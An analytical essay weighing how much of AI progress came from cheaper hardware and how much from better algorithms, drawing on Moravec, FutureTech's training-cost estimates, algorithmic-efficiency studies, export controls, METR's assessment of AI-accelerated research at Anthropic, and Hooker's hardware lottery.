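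The roboticist Hans Moravec had come closer to testing this view. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) reported that computers became about 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, while the power available to a typical AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS (a million instructions per second) because research budgets shrank as fast as computers improved. In the 1950s the few AI centres had the largest computers of the day, but by 1990 a researcher could get 1 MIPS from a $1,000 personal computer. The power available to AI programs then doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and programs that read print, transcribed speech and steered vans began to work.

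Chess was the exception. From 1960 on, computer companies lent chess programmers their best machines, and chess programs improved steadily from beginner's level in 1956 to world champion in 1997. Moravec credits a few good ideas and, above all, a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences a machine could examine. The field that kept its access to fast computers advanced while the others stalled, as we would expect if hardware set the pace. But chess also has exact rules, and its programmers, unlike researchers in vision and speech, knew from the start how to turn extra speed into better results.

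Moravec also made a forecast from hardware alone. Robot vision programs needed about 1,000 MIPS to do the work of a human retina, and the brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he put the brain at 100 million MIPS. He expected cheap machines to reach that in the 2020s, and wrote in *Power and Presence* (1998) that the arrival of intelligent machines "is paced by the growth of computing power". At the H100's 2022 price, $1,000 buys about 29 trillion FLOP/s, within a factor of four of the 100 trillion instructions per second he estimated for the brain. The match is loose because a FLOP is not the same as an instruction. Algorithms also improved over those years, so the forecast's rough accuracy doesn't show how much of the progress came from hardware.

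### The FutureTech argument

Zach Brown and Alex Fogelson made the fullest case that hardware set the pace in *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?*, a 2026 essay from the MIT research group FutureTech. They list four inputs to AI progress: algorithms, data, hardware efficiency, and money to spend on hardware and data. They argue that for most of 70 years hardware efficiency was the input that held progress back, while the others were available or could have been.

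People who think hardware set the pace begin with the history of the ideas. In 1948 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, showed that statistics could predict the next piece of an English text from the pieces before it. He also introduced entropy, the basis of the measures researchers still use to score such predictions. In 1957 Frank Rosenblatt invented the perceptron, an early version of the units in today's networks, and by 1962 he was discussing networks with many layers. Researchers discovered early versions of backpropagation several times before it came into general use in the mid-1980s. In 1990 Jeffrey Elman combined the two lines of work by proposing to train a neural network to predict the next word.

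Brown and Fogelson argue that data and algorithms follow from compute. Nobody could collect internet-scale text until hundreds of millions of people had cheap computers and were writing on them. They concede that the 1960s lacked some key algorithms, but argue that researchers with more compute would probably have found these sooner, because impressive results would have attracted people and money and shown which directions were promising.

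That leaves the possibility that early researchers could have bought more computers. Brown and Fogelson test this by estimating what a model on the scale of Anthropic's Claude Opus, which they put at roughly 10²⁶ FLOP, would cost on hardware from three different years.

| | 1946 | 2012 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | ENIAC, the US Army's first electronic computer | Titan, the fastest supercomputer of its day | Rented H100s |
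| Price used | $487,000 to build | $97 million to build | $1.50 per chip per hour |
| Peak speed used | 500 FLOP/s | 27 quadrillion FLOP/s | 990 trillion FLOP/s per chip |
| Share of peak assumed | 100% | 25% | 40% |
| Years of use | 9 | 7 | – |
| Cost of 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026 dollars | 9 billion trillion | 12 billion | 105 million |

Nine years of electricity for ENIAC, at 150 kilowatts and 2 cents per kilowatt-hour, adds about $237,000 to the building cost, for a total of about $724,000. In that time the machine could do 1.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP, so a million FLOP cost about $5. At that rate, 10²⁶ FLOP would cost $8.6 × 10²¹ after adjusting for inflation, which is about 70 million times the world's current annual output. The inputs for the other two machines also reproduce the published totals.

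### Checking the estimate

Brown and Fogelson then make a mistake in comparing the totals. They write that the cost fell 719 trillion-fold between 1946 and 2012, but dividing $8.6 × 10²¹ by $12 billion gives about 720 billion. The mistake also affects two of their other figures. They say that efficiency gains before 2012 were 6 trillion times those since, which should be 6 billion, and that before 2012 hardware efficiency grew almost 2,000 times as much as investment, which should be 1.7 times.

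Even the corrected ratio of 6 billion means little, because it compares 66 years of gains with 14. A 720-billion-fold fall over 66 years is an improvement of 51% a year, and a 114-fold fall over 14 years is an improvement of 40% a year. Hardware efficiency has been improving only a little more slowly than before, though Brown and Fogelson call the recent gains "minimal".

Their measure of investment has a separate problem. They assume investment grew 1.5-fold a year up to 2012 and 4.3-fold a year afterwards, which matches the rates Sevilla and colleagues found for training compute. But growth in compute already includes the effect of cheaper hardware. Dividing it by the growth in hardware efficiency gives the growth in spending.

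| Growth per year | 1946–2012 | 2012–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 1.5× | 4.3× |
| Hardware efficiency | 1.5× | 1.4× |
| Spending per model (compute ÷ efficiency) | 1.0× | 3.1× |

This supports part of the argument better than the original comparison did. Up to 2012, cheaper hardware accounts for all the growth in a typical model's compute, and spending per model stayed flat. *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2020) reached the same conclusion from other data, finding that the cost of running neural networks was "largely stable" for decades while hardware improved about 50,000-fold. The evidence is not fully independent, since the FutureTech essay grew out of a talk by Neil Thompson. After 2012, hardware efficiency improved almost as fast as before, and the sudden acceleration in compute came from higher spending.

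The three prices are also not directly comparable, because they use different number formats. Titan's 27 quadrillion FLOP/s is its speed with 64-bit numbers, the format scientists use for physical simulations, whereas the H100's 990 trillion is for 16-bit numbers. Neural networks in 2012 trained with 32-bit numbers. According to HPCwire's *NVIDIA Unveils 1.3 Teraflop GPU for Supercomputing* (2012), the K20X, the GPU that did most of Titan's arithmetic, was three times as fast with 32-bit numbers as with 64-bit ones. Using the 32-bit speed cuts the 2012 price to about $4 billion and the fall since then to just under 40-fold, or 30% a year.

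If the H100 also used 64-bit numbers, it would reach only 67 trillion FLOP/s, according to NVIDIA, and the cost would have fallen only 8-fold. Neural networks train well with shorter numbers, so this is the wrong test for them, but it shows that most of the 114-fold gain comes from the change of format and the circuits built for it. Brown and Fogelson rightly did not use NVIDIA's advertised speed of 1,979 trillion FLOP/s for the H100's 16-bit arithmetic, which assumes that many of the numbers are zeros and the chip can skip them. Without that assumption, the speed is half as high, according to the University of Tübingen's *H100* page.

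The rent on an H100 also covers the server around it, the electricity and the owner's profit, while the Titan figure covers construction and power. If the H100s were bought at $34,000 each and run for seven years, as Titan was, the chips alone would cost about $39 million. This mismatch understates the recent fall in cost, although the difference in number formats overstates it. Brown and Fogelson also assumed that Titan reached 25% of its peak speed because two AI models judged the figure reasonable. If Titan had reached the 40% they assume for the H100, the 2012 cost would be more than a third lower. Measured from the gaming cards that trained AlexNet, the price of arithmetic has fallen only about 9-fold.

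None of these corrections changes the conclusion about 1946. Even if the estimate were a thousand times too high, training a modern model would still have cost tens of thousands of times the world's annual output, so nobody could have done it in Shannon's day, whatever they knew about algorithms.

The claim about 2012 is weaker. Brown and Fogelson say that a government or a very large company could in principle have paid the $12 billion. But that price covers about 67 Titans for seven years each. Finishing in 100 days would have taken about 1,700 Titans, which would have cost about $166 billion to build. With 32-bit arithmetic, it would have taken about 570 machines, costing $55 billion. The machines would still have been useful afterwards, but the buyer would have had to pay the full cost of building them up front.

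### What researchers wrote about slow computers

Researchers complained about slow computers from the beginning. Thompson and colleagues quote Rosenblatt, who wrote in 1960 that as a network's connections multiply, "the burden on a conventional digital computer soon becomes excessive". They also quote the machine-learning researcher Léon Bottou, who later judged that computer vision, the perceptron's most obvious use, needed far more computing power than was available in the 1960s.

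For the decades that followed, Brown and Fogelson cite a survey by Widrow and Lehr (1990), *30 Years of Adaptive Neural Networks*, which says that most researchers simulated their networks on ordinary computers and that "speed limitations" kept the networks relatively small. The FutureTech essay ends the quotation there, but Widrow and Lehr went on to say in the same sentence that small networks had already solved some surprisingly difficult problems. Networks with fewer than 150 units had controlled simulated vehicles, generated speech and detected undersea mines.

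The survey also gives a reason for slow progress that is unrelated to computer speed. In the 1960s Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford built networks whose units output either +1 or −1. They failed to find a rule for training several layers of such units and moved to signal processing for about 20 years. Backpropagation needs units whose output changes smoothly, because otherwise the chain rule gives no useful gradient. Paul Werbos developed a version for neural networks in 1971 and published it in his 1974 dissertation, but it remained almost unknown until David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised it in the mid-1980s. A faster computer would not have given Widrow's group the missing rule, though it might have encouraged them to keep looking.

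In later course slides from *Neural Networks for Machine Learning*, Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues list what they call the real reasons most machine-learning researchers had abandoned backpropagation by the late 1990s. Computers were thousands of times too slow, labelled datasets were hundreds of times too small, and deep networks were too small and started from badly chosen weights. Hardware comes first on the list and also explains why the networks were too small, but the choice of starting weights is a matter of method.

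Moravec's history raises a different difficulty for FutureTech. Brown and Fogelson say that inefficient hardware, not a lack of money, held back early researchers. But if AI programs stayed at 1 MIPS for 30 years while computers improved 100,000-fold, falling budgets must have cancelled out the gain. A medium-sized AI laboratory's machine cost a few million dollars in the 1960s, which would have bought thousands of MIPS in 1990, at $1,000 per MIPS. Thompson and colleagues, however, found that the compute used by neural networks grew in step with hardware. Both accounts can be right, because Moravec was describing the speed of machines used across AI and robotics, and a network can also use more compute by training for longer. On Moravec's account, a field with steady funding could have tried larger networks well before 1990, although a model of 10²⁶ FLOP would still have been far out of reach.

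### Methods that arrived after the hardware

Critics of the hardware view point out that some of the most important methods appeared only after GPUs were in use. ReLU and better ways of choosing the starting weights spread around 2010, and the transformer dates from 2017. They argue that if faster chips had been enough, the older methods would have worked on them.

Older methods were enough for recognizing handwritten digits. Cireşan and colleagues set their record with tanh units and starting weights drawn at random from a fixed range between −0.05 and 0.05. The argument that hardware set the pace is weaker for harder problems, since the AlexNet team said that their experiments depended on ReLU.

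In the AlexNet team's small test, ReLU cut the number of training steps sixfold. If compute per euro was growing 100- to 1,000-fold a decade, as Cireşan and colleagues thought, hardware would have provided a sixfold gain in about three or four years. By that measure a good activation function was valuable, but it could not have made up for the slow hardware of the 1960s.

The transformer is harder for the hardware view to explain, because it came well after the hardware it needed. Training it took about 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, only 15 times as much as AlexNet. At FutureTech's 2012 price of about $120 per 10¹⁸ FLOP, that would have cost roughly $840 on Titan, which any university could have afforded five years before the transformer was invented.

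Brown and Fogelson reply that more compute would have brought the remaining ideas sooner. Developers do spend much more compute on experiments than on final runs, so the $840 leaves out most of the cost of finding a good design. Cheaper experiments might have produced the transformer in 2014 or 2015. But this is speculation, and a defender could use the same argument to credit hardware with any algorithm, however late it arrived. Still, a five-year gap is short compared with the half-century between Rosenblatt's perceptron and AlexNet. Even if algorithms alone determined when in the 2010s the transformer appeared, the price of compute would explain why it did not appear in the 1970s.

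### Whether compute was scarce before the 2020s

Some people who follow the field think deep learning was not short of compute until recently, when AI products became profitable enough for companies to queue for H100s. Before that, they say, a laboratory that wanted more compute could buy it, and few wanted much more.

The price of AlexNet's training run partly supports the view that hardware set the pace. The run took 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, which comes to about $56 at FutureTech's 2012 price. At Cireşan's rate of improvement, 100- to 1,000-fold per decade, the same computation would have cost between $6,000 and $60,000 in 2002 and between $600,000 and $60 million in 1992. The 1992 cost was a real barrier for a university, which fits Hinton's "thousands of times too slow". By 2002 a well-funded laboratory could have afforded at least a single run, but it would still have lacked ImageNet and any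 good reason to believe that the run would work.

More compute did not always help, either. The largest network that Coates and colleagues trained in 2013 did worse than their smaller one, so they were limited by their knowledge of how to use the chips they had.

Other researchers of the time, including the AlexNet team, did feel short of compute. Thompson and colleagues quote a 2009 description of deep learning as "too slow for large-scale applications", and this slowness had forced researchers to use smaller models or fewer examples.

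Thompson and colleagues also looked for a link between compute and results in 1,058 research papers. On ImageNet, the amount of arithmetic in one pass through the network explained 43% of the variation in performance, and halving the error rate took about 500 times as much compute. Adding time as a crude stand-in for better algorithms explained another 12% and did not weaken the link with compute. A correlation across published models cannot prove that compute caused the gains, and nearly half of the variation remains unexplained. But if compute had been plentiful, the link should not have been so strong and persistent.

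Much of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "short of compute". Researchers before the 2020s were short of compute in the sense that they could have used more than they had. But they could have bought far more with larger budgets, which their funders did not yet see a reason to provide. Cheap hardware mattered in 2012 because it let a graduate student use two gaming cards to produce a result that persuaded others to spend millions.

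## The view that algorithms have done as much

People who credit algorithms with as much progress as hardware rely on measurements of how much compute it takes to reach a fixed score on a particular test as methods improve. In 2012, training AlexNet took nearly a week on two gaming graphics cards. Seven years later, better network designs and training methods let researchers reach the same accuracy with about a fortieth of the arithmetic.

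### AlexNet's accuracy for 44 times less compute

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, used AlexNet's accuracy as their standard. Their copy of the network named the right object within five guesses for 79.1% of ImageNet photographs. (The stronger version that won the 2012 contest reached 84.7%.) They then trained later networks, mostly from public code with the recommended settings, and counted the FLOP each needed to reach 79.1%. The table splits each network's saving into fewer passes through the data and less arithmetic per pass.

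| Network | Year | Reduction in passes | Reduction in FLOP per pass | Reduction in total compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 1× | 1× | 1× |
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 11× | 0.38× | 4.3× |
| MobileNet | 2017 | 8.2× | 1.35× | 11× |
| ShuffleNet | 2017 | 3.8× | 5.5× | 21× |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 2018 | 4.5× | 5.5× | 25× |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 2019 | 22× | 2.0× | 44× |

GoogLeNet did 2.6 times as much arithmetic as AlexNet per pass through the training data, but it needed so many fewer passes that it took less arithmetic overall to reach the same accuracy. EfficientNet-b0 reached AlexNet's accuracy in 4 passes instead of 90. Over the seven-year period, algorithmic efficiency doubled about every 16 months. Moore's law, at a doubling every two years, would have given an 11-fold gain in hardware efficiency. That is a fair benchmark, since Epoch AI's measured trend for 32-bit arithmetic per dollar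 gives about a tenfold gain over seven years.

Hernandez and Brown attribute the gain to several changes but did not measure each one's share. Later networks left out many of the connections between units. Batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network during training, had cut the arithmetic needed to match another network's accuracy by a factor of 14. Designers also learned to size networks better for the task, and EfficientNet's designers used an automated search over possible designs.

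The figure of 44 depends on choices that could easily have been different. AlexNet had reached 78.8% accuracy after 62 of its 90 training passes, and stopping there would have reduced the gain to 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown also changed the training schedule for the later networks so that the learning rate fell smoothly instead of in steps. Before that change, many networks reached AlexNet's accuracy at exactly the pass where the learning rate dropped, and the change often raised their measured efficiency by a factor of two to four.

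They found a similar rate at the higher accuracy of ResNet-50, which took 10 times less compute to match four years later. The compute figures OpenAI lists for that comparison give a ratio of 23, so the gain may have been faster than the paper reports. Other tasks improved more quickly. In English-to-French translation, the transformer beat an earlier system with 61 times less compute after three years. AlphaZero, DeepMind's second self-taught Go program, needed 8 times less compute than the first after one year. That is weak evidence about the field, because a single group made the gain on its own system.

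### Why the two gains multiply

The factor of 44 measures the drop in the number of operations, which doesn't depend on the chip. Moore's law lowers the price of each operation, so its factor of 11 is separate from the 44. People sometimes treat the 11 as part of the 44, which would leave algorithms with only a factor of 4. A reader raised this question under *True Stories of Algorithmic Improvement*, an essay about the OpenAI result.

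Suppose a training run in 2012 needs 440 units of arithmetic at $1 a unit, so it costs $440. By 2019 a better method needs only 10 units, a 44-fold reduction. If chips had not improved, the run would cost $10. If chips had become 11 times cheaper per unit of arithmetic but the method had not changed, it would cost $40. With both improvements, it costs about 91 cents, a 484-fold reduction (44 times 11).

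In a public contest called DAWNBench, the cost of training a network to ResNet-50's accuracy fell from $2,323 to $12.60 in less than a year. Better algorithms contributed to that 184-fold fall, but so did better chips, cheaper cloud rental and programs that used more of each chip's speed, so the price alone does not measure the effect of any one of them.

Hernandez and Brown call the product of training compute and algorithmic efficiency "effective compute". OpenAI compares this measure to dollars adjusted for inflation, because a FLOP achieved more in 2019 than in 2012. OpenAI estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. Over the same period, the algorithmic efficiency of training to AlexNet's level of performance grew 25-fold, so effective compute grew 7.5 million-fold.

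Compute doubled about 18 times, and algorithmic efficiency fewer than 5 times. Moore's law would account for 3 of the 18 doublings, and higher spending and the use of more chips at once for most of the others. On these figures, algorithms did more than cheaper chips but much less than compute as a whole. Both sides of the dispute can therefore cite the same paper, depending on whether they compare gains from algorithms with the fall in the price of arithmetic or with the growth in the amount developers bought.

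Hernandez and Brown think 25-fold is too low, because their method can only start counting once some network has reached the standard, so it leaves out the ideas that made AlexNet possible. They imagine scaling up DQN, an early DeepMind program that learned to play video games, until it could play Go as well as AlphaGo, and guess that this could easily take 1,000 times as much compute as AlphaGo. They suggest that counting such new capabilities might raise the total by a factor of 100 or more. The objection is sound, but nobody can run the experiment, and they concede that for some old methods the answer would be so large that it would mean little.

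Gains of this size are common elsewhere in computing. A review by Katja Grace, cited by Hernandez and Brown, found that algorithmic gains in chess, Go, physics simulation and other problems were 50–100% as large as those from hardware. On a set of 1,892 scheduling and planning problems, commercial software doubled in speed every 13 months for 21 years, with hardware held constant. The software became roughly 700,000 times faster over that period, compared with a gain of about 1,500 times from Moore's law. However, the chief executive of one of the software companies designed the test.

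*True Stories of Algorithmic Improvement* describes a program that counted which English and French words appear in matching sentences. Reordering its loops cut the work from 90 trillion operations to 10 million. Deep learning has had no single step like that, and the essay presents the 44-fold gain as an example of ordinary improvement.

### Estimates for language models

Since 2020, most of the money has gone into language models rather than image recognition. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the results of many published systems. They found that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved every 8.4 months, or fell about 20,000-fold over ten years. This counts only improvements in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. The total usually quoted from the study is about 22,000-fold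 between 2012 and 2023. Critics dispute that total because some of the gain may exist only for very large models.

The 95% confidence interval for the halving time runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months. Over ten years, the slow end would cut the compute needed for a given level of performance about 300-fold, and the fast end about 100 million-fold. At the slow end, algorithms for language models would have improved about as fast as those for image recognition.

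The interval is so wide partly because developers adopted better algorithms and bigger budgets at the same time, which makes their effects hard to separate statistically. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) tried to separate them in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They first used 1,324 scores from 38 tests to place 179 models on one scale, so that they could compare models that never took the same test. A model and a test have the same position on the scale if the model scores 50% on the test. The further the model is above or below the test, the higher or lower its predicted score. GPT-4 was placed at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65.

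They then assumed that C = k log F + b, where C is a model's position on the scale, F is its training compute, and log is the natural logarithm. The coefficient k measures how much capability rises with compute, and b measures the quality of the training recipe, which includes both algorithms and data. Models of different sizes in one family share a recipe and so have the same b, which means k can be estimated from the differences in their scores and training compute. Across three generations of Meta's Llama models, k averaged 0.168.

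Knowing k, the team could calculate b for every model whose compute they knew. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. A developer would have to multiply compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, to match that gain through compute alone. So the compute needed to reach a given capability fell by a factor of about six each year.

Ho and colleagues also found that the best models gained 0.55 units a year in total. If better algorithms supplied about 0.30 of that, the other 0.25 came from compute, which at the same k means that compute grew about 4.5-fold a year. This is consistent with Epoch AI's separate count of training compute, which gives 4.4- to 5-fold. On this central estimate, algorithms accounted for slightly more than half of the gain.

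The estimate is imprecise despite the fit. The Llama 3.1 models gave a k of 0.12, well below the other two generations. A smaller k means that extra compute improves a model less, so more of the progress has to come from better algorithms, and the estimated gain rises from 4- or 5-fold a year to 20-fold. Ho and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to drop it. With all three generations included, their range runs from 1-fold, which is no progress at all, to 50-fold. When they followed the models with the best recipes instead of the most capable models, they got 9-fold, with a range of 3 to 40.

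The next table compares the estimates. The last column shows the share of growth in effective compute, measured in doublings, that would come from algorithms if training compute grew fivefold a year.

| Source | What it covers | Gain per year | Range | Share from algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 1.7× | Not given | 24% |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pretraining of language models | 2.7× | 1.8–6.3× | 38% |
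| Ho and colleagues | Most capable models | 6× | 1–50× | 53% |
| Ho and colleagues | Models with the best recipes | 9× | 3–40× | 58% |

The figures rise down the table partly because the methods include different things. The two lower rows include every way of raising a test score without more training compute. One of these is the move to reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. This takes compute every time someone uses the model, so some of the apparent gain in algorithmic efficiency in training comes from using more compute at inference.

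Reasoning models also sped up progress. Ho and colleagues found that the best models improved by 0.35 units a year until about April 2024 and by 0.69 units a year afterwards. Epoch AI later found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability, with the trend for reasoning models two to three times as steep as for others. Epoch AI's figures for the largest training runs show no matching jump in compute.

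### Developers short of chips

Export controls provide another test, because developers who can't get enough chips have a strong reason to find methods that need fewer. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, points to DeepSeek-V3, whose final training run took 2.788 million GPU-hours on H800s. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million on H100s, 11 times as many.

An hour on an H800 is close to an hour on an H100 for this purpose, because the two chips have the same peak 16-bit speed. DeepSeek reached 39–44% of peak speed, so its run used about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly a ninth of Llama's 3.8 × 10²⁵. Most of the difference probably comes from DeepSeek's mixture of experts, which passes each token through 37 billion weights, an eleventh of Llama's 405 billion.

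The comparison is a poor measure of how fast algorithms improve. Llama 3.1 came out in July 2024 and DeepSeek-V3 in December. Even if algorithms improved sixfold a year, five months of progress would cut the compute needed by only about half. Mixture of experts predates both models, so the 9-fold gap mostly reflects the difference between a compute-efficient design and a deliberately simple one. The two companies also used different training data, and no single test score shows that the models are equally good.

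GPU-hours for a final run also leave out the experiments that came before it. Josephson's list of DeepSeek's savings includes training in 8-bit numbers, which counts as hardware efficiency. Still, the run shows that a developer with 2,048 restricted chips could train a model near the frontier of the time, which few people expected from so little compute.

Evidence from Moonshot, another Chinese company, supports the opposite conclusion. Chinese developers had been renting NVIDIA chips in data centres abroad, but since November 19, 2026 a US rule has required licences for chips in data centres that supply them with large amounts of computing power. Unnamed sources cited in The Business Times article *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026) said that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses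 access to the overseas chips entirely.

Moonshot makes some of the strongest open models, so it isn't short of algorithmic skill, yet it expects to work at half speed without foreign chips. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that clever developers can do without compute. But this is an anonymously reported forecast of a loss that had not yet happened, and its significance can't be judged without knowing what share of Moonshot's computing the foreign chips supply. Losing only half its pace would be evidence that algorithms can make up for lost compute if Moonshot had lost 90% of its compute, but not if it had lost 50%. The time between releases also doesn't show how large each improvement is.

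### Laboratories where AI does the research

At some developers, AI systems now do much of the research. If these systems find better methods, models should improve faster than the growth in compute can explain. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 looking for this effect. Its staff interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. METR concluded in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

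*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up. The team tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the current speed-up and thought other factors had mattered more in late 2025. If the team is right, most of the extra progress came from getting more out of each FLOP.

The measurement is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses the test-linking method of Ho and colleagues. It gave a speed-up of 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other ways of analysing the tests gave speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9 times.

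When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could be read as a single jump followed by the old rate of progress, but that the unreleased models make that reading hard to defend.

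Outsiders cannot check the strongest evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. Companies usually hide information only if competitors could use it, so the redactions suggest that Anthropic has found methods it considers valuable, but they don't show how valuable those methods are.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, treats progress as the growth of effective compute. She estimates that if progress has doubled in speed while training compute has kept growing at the same rate, algorithmic efficiency must be growing perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. The multiple depends on how much algorithms contributed earlier. If they supplied a share s of the old growth, algorithmic efficiency must now grow 1 + 1/s times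 as fast, because it must supply that share plus an amount equal to all of the old growth.

Cotra's range therefore assumes that algorithms supplied between half and two-thirds of progress, in line with the estimates of Ho and colleagues. If algorithms' share was instead the 38% implied by the 2024 study, they would have to improve 3.6 times as fast. She adds that researchers' work must have sped up even more, perhaps 4 to 9 times, because finding better methods also takes compute for experiments.

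By contrast, Google DeepMind's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), published a few weeks earlier, in October, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI had automated some parts of the work. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026), AI wrote most of Google's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and the company's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above that trend, which Google attributed to more compute and more investment in the organisation.

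The difference between the two companies may be real, since one may use AI in its research more effectively than the other. But the assessments used different indexes, and Google assessed itself while outsiders assessed Anthropic. The index could also rise steadily during rapid algorithmic progress. If better methods had been improving Google's models at a constant rate all along, the report would show no acceleration.

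In an interview published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026). This is hard to reconcile with a report from the month before that credited compute and investment. Either AI's contribution grew quickly in a few weeks, or it was already helping in October but too little for the company's index to detect. A remark in an interview is weaker evidence than a report based on measurements, particularly since faster releases are good news for Google DeepMind.

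## The view that hardware decides which algorithms succeed

Hernandez and Brown multiply the gain from algorithms by the gain from cheaper chips, which assumes that the two are independent. In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, argues that they are not. She uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases where an idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals. If she is right, ranking hardware against algorithms makes little sense, because the algorithms anyone can measure are mostly those that ran well on the chips of the day. For example, the 44-fold reduction in training compute since AlexNet came from networks that suited GPUs, and nobody knows how far other kinds of networks would have come on other kinds of chips.

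### Why neural networks waited

Hooker's main example is deep learning itself. She traces versions of backpropagation to 1963, 1976 and 1988, a convolutional network to 1982, and the combination of the two to 1989. Yet most researchers accepted deep networks only in the 2010s. Hooker blames the delay on the CPU, which fetches its data through a single channel to memory. Multiplying large matrices fills that channel and leaves the processor waiting, a problem called the von Neumann bottleneck. GPUs, which were made for video games, happened to ease it.

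Slow memory explains less than she suggests. Lee and colleagues found that a GTX 280 multiplied matrices only about four times as fast as a well-programmed CPU. That gain is useful, but it does not support her statement that training networks of several layers on CPUs "simply wasn't possible". She also contrasts Google's 16,000 CPU cores with a system of four GPUs, but Coates and colleagues used twelve, and most of the difference came from software.

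Slow computers are also not enough to show that there was a hardware lottery. If every method ran slowly, hardware delayed the whole field, which is what Brown and Fogelson argue. Hooker has to show that the machines of the time suited some ideas better than others, and her best evidence concerns symbolic AI.

### Symbolic AI and the first neural hardware

From the 1960s to the mid-1980s, most AI researchers worked on symbolic AI, in which programmers write knowledge as facts and logical rules. The languages LISP and Prolog handled such rules well, and AI students had to master at least one of them. Companies sold computers built to run LISP. Researchers who wanted to build neural networks had no obvious language until Matlab offered tools for them in 1992, and specialised packages such as Torch appeared only in the early 2000s.

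Yann LeCun, a pioneer of convolutional networks, agreed in *Deep Learning Hardware* (2019) that hardware and software had greatly influenced neural-network research. According to a reader's notes on the paper, *[Read Paper] Deep Learning Hardware* (2020), he blamed the field's decline in the mid-1990s on slow computers, the effort of writing flexible simulation programs, the reluctance of many institutions to share code, and the small number of applications that justified collecting large labelled datasets.

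Speed tests from the period show how badly LISP computers suited neural networks. Zhang, Mckenna and colleagues compared several machines around 1989 in *An Efficient Implementation of the Back-propagation Algorithm on the Connection Machine CM-2*. The table also includes two parallel computers that other groups tested and the graphics card that Cireşan and colleagues used in 2010.

| Machine | Multiply-adds per second | Weights trained per second |
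|---|---|---|
| Symbolics 3600, a LISP computer | 35,000 | – |
| Sun 3, a workstation | 250,000 | – |
| Cray X-MP, a supercomputer | 50 million | – |
| Connection Machine CM-2 | 180 million | 40 million |
| Ring Array Processor | 574 million | 106 million |
| IBM GF11 | – | 900 million |
| GTX 280 graphics card | – | 5 billion (peak) |

The LISP computer was seven times slower than an ordinary workstation, so a laboratory equipped for symbolic AI had good reason to think neural networks impractical, as one would expect from Hooker's argument.

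But Hooker is wrong about two of the other machines. She lists the Connection Machine and the Ring Array Processor among computers whose designers favoured logic programming and which suited neural networks poorly. The Connection Machine ran backpropagation more than three times as fast as the Cray. Kohn, Bilmes and colleagues, in *Software for ANN training on a Ring Array Processor*, wrote that they had built their machine "with ANN [artificial neural network] algorithms in mind". They used it every day for speech recognition and reported training studies that would have taken more than a century on a workstation.

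Fast parallel hardware for neural networks existed by about 1990. Witbrock and Zagha (1989) measured the GF11, an experimental IBM computer, at nearly a fifth of the GTX 280's peak speed with only 356 of its 566 processors working. At that speed, training the network that set the 2010 handwriting record would have taken about a month, if the network fitted in its memory. But only a few researchers could use such a machine, whereas GPUs were later sold in computer shops.

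Price matters more to Hooker's case than the design of the machines. The engineering blog Computer Architecture Today lists neural-network chips from Siemens, Philips, IBM, Intel and others in the late 1980s and 1990s. In 1991 the start-up Adaptive Solutions offered a complete neural computer for $55,000, about 100 times what a GTX 580 gaming card cost in 2010. Millions of gamers shared the cost of designing each new GPU, while the makers of neural chips had to recover their costs from a few laboratories and companies. Hooker concludes that such chips had too few users to survive without a consumer market. Her argument is convincing, though LeCun's point about data suggests that cheaper chips would still have had few profitable uses.

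### How specialised chips favour the current method

Hooker worries most about the period since general-purpose chips stopped improving quickly. Almost every program benefited while CPUs kept getting faster, but an accelerator speeds up only the operations its designers chose. Hooker cites an estimate that a new chip costs $30–80 million and takes two to three years to develop, and that it pays off only if customers will need it for more than three years. Chip companies therefore build for methods that already have paying users.

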